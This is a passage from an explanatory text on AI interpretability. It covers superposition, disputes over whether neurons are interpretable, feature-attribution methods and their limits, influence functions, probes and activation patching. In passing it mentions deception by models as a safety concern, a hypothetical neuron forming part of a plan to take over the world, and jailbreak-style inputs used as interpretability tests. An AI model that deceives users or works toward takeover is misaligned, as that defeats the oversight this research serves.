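A later part of the network checks for a concept by multiplying A's activation by the first number in that concept's row and B's by the second, then adding the results. Suppose a total above 0.5 means the concept is present. For a text about a dog, A is 1 and B is 0. "Dog" scores 1, "apple" and "rain" score 0.31, and the other two score −0.81, so the network correctly detects only the dog. Someone who looked at neuron A alone would find it active for dogs, apples and rain, and might conclude that it made no sense.

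The arrangement fails when certain concepts occur together. For a text about a dog and a heart, the network adds the two rows, giving 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B. "Dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each, while "apple" scores 0.62, so the network wrongly detects an apple. If each concept appears independently in one text in 100, two or more will appear together in about one text in 1,000. Half the possible pairs cause this kind of mistake, so it happens in about one text in 2,000.

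Superposition suits features that are rarely present, in networks that can tolerate occasional errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that common features, and those important for safety, may need their own directions, with less overlap.

Small artificial networks do behave like this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites 2022 experiments by Nelson Elhage and colleagues which showed that superposition definitely occurs in some situations, but the researchers had chosen the features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests this more realistically, using features that a language model learned from ordinary text. A layer of 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate one with 8,192, only a few of which are active at a time. The narrow layer copied the wide one closely, with an error of 0.078 on a scale where zero is a perfect copy. This shows that far fewer neurons can do nearly the same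 work, as superposition requires, but it does not prove that ordinary models pack their features in the same way.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes superposition in large language models as still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because networks can develop them even when they have enough neurons for every feature. If the hypothesis is correct, reading neurons one by one is mostly a waste of time. Researchers would first have to separate the features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder like the one OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" feature.

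### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread their evidence in 2020, and that most neurons can be understood directly. Cammarata, who now works at the American company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is neuron 4e:55. Cammarata had seen its pictures of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they had in common. He decided the neuron detects a V shape, such as the outline of a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

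The pool table and the train are good evidence that the neuron detects a V shape, since nobody would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to either. The whiskers and fur in the images from 2020 are harder to explain if the neuron detects only a shape. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. Both descriptions may be partly right.

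Cammarata also has more systematic evidence about InceptionV1. In 2020, the group could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He later trained new versions of the same size on the same data, using later improvements to the network's design, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on the old design and on poor tools for looking at neurons.

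Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, the smallest ones should contain the strangest mixtures. Instead, he found they had broader concepts, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a fair test of superposition, at least in image networks, though it depends on his judgement of which mixtures are strange.

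He attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls *recursive generalization*. As training continues, a neuron comes to respond to meanings related to its first one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

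In a passage the blogger thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to words beginning with "pr", some coded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses, found "pr" words in them, and had the Bengali translated. He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron, a view similar to Ashby's view of memory.

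For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary survey of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people connected with him. A stricter judge could call those separate meanings. Cammarata doesn't consider the exact percentage very important, and included it because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

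Some coverage compared the 90 per cent with a 2023 result from Cammarata's team at OpenAI, which could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, but the two figures measure different things. In 2023, the team had GPT-4 describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL and tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main meaning could still fail that test if its description was poor. Hindustan Times reported a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the standard still differs from the one used in 2023.

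Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, also has a financial interest in the result because it sells interpretability work. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. These interests don't make his findings wrong, but they are a good reason for people outside the company to try to replicate them.

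### The objections

Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic moment, but many specialists were less impressed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the grokking study, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

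This is a serious problem for the 90 per cent figure, because people with enough imagination can find something in common between almost any two things, and Cammarata urges researchers to keep looking until they do. Researchers can check for this by showing judges made-up "neurons" that combine examples from several real ones. If the judges find a single meaning in most of these too, their verdicts on real neurons are weak evidence. The "pr" neuron is more convincing than the V shape because decoding a web address leaves little room for imagination.

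Nanda also worries that even if researchers can name a neuron's main function, it may do something quite different in combination with other neurons. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might form part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active.

Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives both objections and Cammarata's response. He accepts that some people have taken his claims too far, that he has not offered a full solution, and that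 it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata is more hopeful about the longer term. The essay compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer makes the others easier. He therefore thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that concern safety, such as those involved in deception.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right. Every transistor in the 6502 has one simple job, switching a current on or off. Jonas and Kording knew this from the start, but knowing it did not explain how the chip adds two numbers. A list of what each neuron responds to would be more informative, but researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons together produce a sentence.

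### The technical paper

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is one of its five authors. It studies another of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The essay said the paper would also cover Kimi K3, a model with trillions of weights, but the abstract gives results only for the Qwen model.

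The paper's claim is more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that a neuron's strongest activations have a few functions that people can describe briefly.

First they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran. This increased its error in predicting text by only 2.9 per cent, so an observer may be able to ignore most activations. If the same share applied to GPT-2 XL, about 24,000 activations per token would remain. The 2.9 per cent is an average, so the error could have risen much more on a few rare kinds of text.

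They then traced which other parts of the model activated a neuron and which parts used its output. Most neurons had only one function, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second function connected with tornadoes.

Finally, AI programs described the neurons, and the group tested how useful the descriptions were. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the group switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. The guesses repaired 73 per cent of the damage that this method could repair. The descriptions also helped a program write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

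The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and predictions based on its description are wrong for 5 per cent of passages, whether or not the neuron responds to them. Out of 100,000 passages, the predictions will correctly identify 95 of the 100 to which the neuron responds, but will wrongly include 4,995 others, so only about 2 per cent of the positive predictions will be right. The other two tests are stronger evidence, because they used the descriptions to change what happened inside the model.

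testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the group used. The main reason to look inside a model is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. It also suggests checking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would.

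Some support has come from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a research programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two questions that had little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron made the model more likely to write "John".

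Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a single neuron rarely explains an answer. Most of the changed neurons represented concepts related to the fact, which is encouraging for anyone trying to interpret them.

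### Is there always a shorter account?

Cammarata and his critics disagree about how much researchers understand now, which is a separate question from whether a complete understanding is possible. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, has argued since the 1980s that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can predict their outcome faster than running them step by step.

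His favourite example, which he calls Rule 30, is a pattern of black and white squares. The first row has a single black square. Each square in the next row depends on the squares to its upper left, directly above it and to its upper right. If the upper-left square is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the upper-left square is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white.

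In the first ten rows, the middle square is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black and black. Wolfram believes there is no shortcut to finding the colour of the middle square in the millionth row. In 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could determine whether finding the nth colour always takes at least about n steps of work.

A slightly different rule does have a shortcut. It makes a new square black when exactly one of the squares to its upper left and upper right is black. This rule treats left and right alike, so the pattern is symmetrical. The two squares that determine the middle one therefore always match, which makes the middle square white in every row after the first. We can work out its color in the millionth row without calculating the rows before it. Every square is visible under both rules, but as far as anyone knows, only this one allows such an explanation.

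Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He trained very simple systems of this kind by making random changes and keeping those that helped. They learned their tasks, but he could not find any recognisable method in how they worked. He thinks training picks out whatever computation happens to give the right answers, and he sees no reason to expect that people could follow it. He compares the result to a wall made of irregular stones that happen to fit together. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he does not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though researchers may find interesting clues.

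In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue instead that a network that does well on new examples must have learned some real structure in the world, and so contains implicit explanations that people can extract. Their principle of *explanatory optimism* is, roughly, that people can understand the important parts of what a network does, though they may first have to learn new concepts. They present it as a conjecture, and argue that the study of networks' mechanisms cannot succeed unless it is true.

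The two positions are partly compatible, because Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain pockets of regularity. For example, a weather forecaster can be right about tomorrow's rain without following each molecule of air. The disagreement is over whether such regularities cover the model behaviour people care about, such as deceiving users.

Explanatory optimism would gain support if researchers could write a short account of a complex ability in a large model, use it to predict how the model handles unfamiliar inputs, and rebuild that part of the model from the account alone. Nanda's group came close to this for addition, and Olah and colleagues came close for curve detectors, but both tasks are simple. The accounts would also have to grow more slowly than the models. If a model with ten times as many weights needed an explanation ten times as long, nobody could read the explanations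 of the largest models.

Wolfram's view would gain support if making an explanation more accurate always made it much longer, until it was nearly as complicated as the network itself, or if separate teams using different methods kept getting stuck at the same point. Failure is still weak evidence, because researchers may only be missing a concept, as they once were with grokking. A proof is probably out of reach too. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use them to prove that a particular object has no shorter description. A short explanation of a given network would therefore settle the argument in the optimists' favor, but pessimists may never be able to show that none exists.

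## What does tracing an answer to its inputs or training data reveal?

Someone asking about a single answer may not need an explanation of the whole model. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which of her details counted against her, and a publisher may want to know whether a chatbot copied its text. Attribution methods address such questions by scoring how much each part of the input, or each training example, contributed to an output.

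### How to score the inputs

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the earlier loan example, the gradient is 2 for income, −2 for debt and −10 for house moves. For a photograph, a program can compute the gradient for every pixel and show the largest values as bright spots in an image called a saliency map.

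Unlike the bank's gradients, which are the same for every applicant, a neural network's gradients vary with the input. They can also be misleadingly small. If a network assigns a probability of almost 100% to a photograph showing a dog, changing any one pixel hardly affects that probability, so even the pixels that show the dog have gradients close to zero.

LIME, a method from 2016, needs only the model's outputs. It makes altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula like the bank's to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

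SHAP, from 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. SHAP also needs a baseline, such as a typical applicant, to supply values for missing inputs. Starting from the baseline, it switches the inputs to their real values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders:

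φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that leaves out i, and the sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs, the model would have to run on more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them.

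### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose one bank lends only to people who have both a steady job (x1) and a guarantor (x2), so its rule is "x1 AND x2". Another lends to anyone who has at least one of them, so its rule is "x1 OR x2". An applicant with both has inputs (1,1), and both banks lend to her. The baseline is a person with neither, or (0,0). The table gives the change in the output when x1 switches from 0 to 1.

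| Order of switching | Change due to x1 under AND | Change due to x1 under OR |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same reasoning gives x2 a score of 0.5 under both rules. But if the applicant loses her job, the first bank will turn her down and the second will still lend. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which rule a bank used or whether losing the job would change its decision.

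The tie is unavoidable because Shapley's scores must add up to the difference between the actual and baseline outputs, which is 1 here, and inputs with interchangeable roles must get equal shares. But knowing what the bank would decide for someone with a guarantor and no job would be enough to settle the matter.

### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

Saliency maps often look convincing because they pick out the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change.

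Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps throughout. These looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost any relation to the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

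Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They point out that if an explanation of medical scans stayed the same after someone shuffled the diagnoses, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Later researchers questioned how much the weight test proves. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result depends on the pictures. When a picture contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. In new pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different when the network's weights were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image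 and text classification* (2021) found that methods using unmodified gradients, including a version of SHAP, do react to random weights. It suggested that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier, so a map could pass the test without being accurate.

Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "flute".

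### When scores are no better than guessing

An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help her. Suppose she earns €40,000, the baseline is €20,000, and two banks, A and B, score people on income alone. Bank B runs a subsidised scheme for people on modest incomes.

| Income | Bank A's score | Bank B's score |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 50 | 50 |
| €30,000 | 55 | 70 |
| €40,000 | 60 | 60 |
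| €50,000 | 65 | 50 |

When a model has only one input, SHAP assigns that input the whole difference between the model's output and the baseline, so income gets +10 at both banks. But a pay rise would help the applicant at Bank A and hurt her at Bank B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

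- The method is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- The method is *linear*, meaning that if the model simply adds up separate contributions from each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

They also make two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the example and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough for any behaviour near the example to occur together with many kinds of behaviour further away, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

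Under these conditions, for any score and any behaviour near the example, there is a model that has both. A user who knows only the score therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance at telling whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the input matters at all. For instance, a test guaranteed to detect 80 per cent of real effects can't be guaranteed to rule out more than 20 per cent of the inputs that have no effect, which is no better than reporting an effect at random 80 per cent of the time.

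This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on almost all of them. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was reliable on the images.

The mistake can matter in medicine. In 2021 Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study eligibility rules for cancer trials, and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues object that an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output.

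In a linear model like the first bank's formula, the scores still generally show what each input does. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to an input. For larger changes, the user can alter the input and run the model again.

Testing how inputs affect an output can take many runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing the inputs by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the inputs. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials are enough to detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time for a single input, but ten inputs together require about 20,000 trials.

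### The case for simpler models

Rudin, of Duke University, thinks nobody should use a black box for an important decision if an understandable model would do as well. She argues that a separate explanation can never match the black box exactly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

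An explanation can also match the outputs for the wrong reasons. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race could reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't use it. Any racial bias in COMPAS might instead come from skewed arrest records.

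Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
- The person has more than three earlier offences.

The list makes about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS is also opaque because outsiders lack access to it. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the program if its owner published it.

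Her strongest evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), contestants had to use a black box to predict who would default on a loan and then explain the black box, because the organisers assumed no understandable model could be as accurate. A 2024 paper of the same name by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues reports that an eight-layer neural network was right 72.2 per cent of the time on these data. An understandable model that adds up points was right 73.8 per cent of the time, and a decision tree with seven possible endpoints was right about 72 per cent of the time. These differences are within the variation between tests.

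Rudin attributes such results to noise. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently, so no model can predict both correctly, and a complicated model may fit chance patterns in its training data. Many different models then do about equally well, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that some of them are likely to be simple. She contrasts this with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Neural networks are far better at such tasks.

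The FICO models also show that an attribution score describes a model and not necessarily the world. When Rudin and colleagues shuffled an outside risk rating among the applicants, the loss rose by 18 per cent for one good model, a set of decision trees, but by only 1 per cent for the points model. Someone who looked at only one of these models might draw the wrong conclusion about what causes people to default.

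Other tests are less favourable to simple models. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven tabular datasets and scored them out of 1. XGBoost, a popular black box, beat both logistic regression and ordinary decision trees on all seven. The gap between XGBoost and the better of those two was 0.015 on some datasets and 0.19 on others. Rudin could reply that her tree-building programs search for the best tree, which ordinary ones don't do. A neural network designed to be easier to interpret also came within 0.004 of XGBoost on the dataset with the largest gap.

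Newer black boxes have raised the standard for predictive performance. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from the developers of one such model, says that the ten best methods in a public ranking for tabular data are all either large pre-trained networks or heavily tuned automated systems. Another network from the same series beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Lending is one of Rudin's main examples, so this result counts against her argument, though even a consistent advantage can be too small to matter to a bank.

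Finding a good simple model may also take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 understandable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the features of the data could not be used to predict which would do best, so a developer may have to try several. Rudin has proposed that companies selling black boxes should at least have to report how accurate an understandable model would be, which would show the trade-off in each case.

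Her argument does not yet extend to language models. In AIhub's August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for these models. A hospital could replace a risk score with seven rules, but nobody has written a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. She accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or a person can check the output.

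### Which training examples mattered?

Researchers can also trace an answer to the model's training data. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if its developer added one more example to that data.

A model with one weight illustrates the calculation. Training sets the weight to the average of the training numbers 2, 4 and 6, which is 4. Adding the number 10 and retraining would raise the weight to 5.5. An influence function estimates the increase by subtracting the present weight from the new number and dividing by the number of existing examples. The result is 6 divided by 3, or 2, so the predicted weight is 6. The estimate is too high because one new example is a large change to a set of three. With 999 examples averaging 4, the estimated increase would be about 0.1% too high.

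Larger models need a further step, because changing one weight alters the best values for the others. The general formula is:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the error on example z changes with each weight, and ∇f describes how the output being traced changes with each weight. H is a table, with a row and a column for every weight, that records how the weights interact in the training error. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries.

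In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of this table to study models up to that size. In larger models, the influential texts were related to the output in more abstract ways. Surprisingly, a text's influence dropped almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. A sentence that names a country and then its capital may therefore do little to help a model name the country when given the capital.

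An influence score only estimates a training text's causal effect on an answer. Testing that effect directly would mean training the model again without the text, which takes too much computation to do often with a large model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tried influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating H and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has settled on final weights, which the calculation assumes. More fundamentally, a change in the weights does not reliably correspond to a change in the model's behavior.

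Even a test with known answers can fail to identify which texts a model learned a fact from. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers train a language model further on a collection of short texts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. An attribution method then has to find the texts that state each fact. But the model could have inferred a fact from other texts instead of learning it from one that states it.

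*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) makes the more modest claim that its program can search trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. The program looks for the longest match starting at each word of the answer, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It searches a sorted index of the training data by repeatedly halving the range, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary, so an index of a trillion entries takes only about 40 halvings.

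*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion, parts of which match text in the training data. The matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and part of the sentence about the Eurovision Song Contest that follows. This proves that those words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from any particular page. The same words may appear on hundreds of fan sites, and a model could also compose a common phrase without copying it.

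The lack of a match also proves little, since the model may have paraphrased its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. A search for matching words also wouldn't explain subliminal learning, in which one model can pass a liking for cats to another through lists of numbers.

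Outsiders can use OLMoTrace only on models whose developers share the training data, which rules out gpt-oss.

### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted where language models would fail by asking what problem training had prepared the models to solve. They did not look at weights or search for particular training texts. Language models learn to predict the next token in text, mostly from the internet, so they expected the models to do better on common tasks and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. They expected this to hold even for tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

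One such task is decoding a simple cipher. In rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with no everyday use.

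In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or answer was likely. Models have improved greatly since, so these results do not show that today's models still make the same mistakes.

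Ashby's visitor could explain the dog's fear of cars by learning about the accident, without seeing the trace it had left in the dog. McCoy and colleagues similarly used a model's training history in place of its weights. From that history they could predict which kinds of question would be hard, but they could not determine how GPT-4 decoded the messages it got right. Two networks trained on the same task might use different methods, as the networks that learned modular addition did.

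*Embers of Autoregression* still calls it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can decode rot-13 at all, although Weizenbaum's maxim would suggest that knowing the models' training history should make them seem trivial.

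## What does studying the mechanism inside a model reveal?

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may first compute that Dallas is in Texas, or it may have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin. The answer is the same either way, but researchers who have the weights can look for a representation of Texas in the activations. If they find one, they still have to show that the model uses it to reach the answer, and how.

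### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To build a probe for Texas, a researcher could collect prompts about many cities, half of them Texan, run the model on each and record the activations at one layer and one token. A program then looks for weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

close to 1 for the Texan prompts and close to 0 for the others. Here a is the list of activations, and w · a means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. The researcher then tries the formula on cities that played no part in the fitting.

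A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations in a form that a simple formula can extract, but not that the model uses it. A tiny model might have two activations, one that is 1 for Texan cities and one that is 1 for cities beginning with D. If its answer depends only on the first, a probe can still read the second perfectly, even though changing it would never alter the answer. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a model's activations normally preserve the whole prompt, so they contain a great deal that a probe might find.

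### Predicting what a probe will find

A probe is more informative when a theory predicts its result in advance. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made such a prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They illustrate their theory with a machine that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. Someone who starts reading partway through does not know which stage the machine has reached, but can work out the probability of each stage. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities, taken together, a belief.

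| Digits read so far | Next stage is "emit 0" | Next stage is "emit 1" | Next stage is "emit a random digit" | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The general rule for updating a belief η after reading a digit x is:

η(new) = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

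The table T(x) gives, for each pair of stages, the probability that the machine emits x and moves from the first to the second. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The last two rows of the table have the same odds for the next digit but different odds for the digit after it. After 1, 0, 1, that second digit is certain to be 0, while after 1, 0 it will be 1 three times out of four. A network that treated the two situations as the same would predict the next digit just as well but would do worse later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected networks trained only to predict the next token to keep track of the whole belief.

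Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For a more complicated machine, the theory predicted that these points would form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small network on this machine's output, then fitted a linear formula to estimate the three probabilities from the network's 64 activations. When they plotted the estimates, the points formed the predicted fractal.

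They also checked that the formula was not forcing the activations into the expected shape. A formula fitted to 20 per cent of the examples still worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted formula put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also took shape gradually during training.

A second machine emitted two random digits followed by a digit that depended on both. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state give the same odds for the next digit, which made it a better test of whether a network stores more than its next prediction. Distances between points in the network closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched differences in the next-digit odds much less well (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers.

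Like Ashby's Observer Two, the network here never received the machine's hidden stage as input. It learned during training to recover the stage from earlier outputs.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions. Their machines had only three to five hidden states and emitted two or three kinds of token. A language has far more possible states than a model has activations, so a language model could store such beliefs only in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for a language to compare them with the model's.

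### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. For the Dallas question, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt, which gives "Austin".
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which gives "Sacramento", and save the activations.
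3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations with those saved from the Oakland run.
4. See how far the answer has moved towards "Sacramento", then repeat with other layers and tokens.

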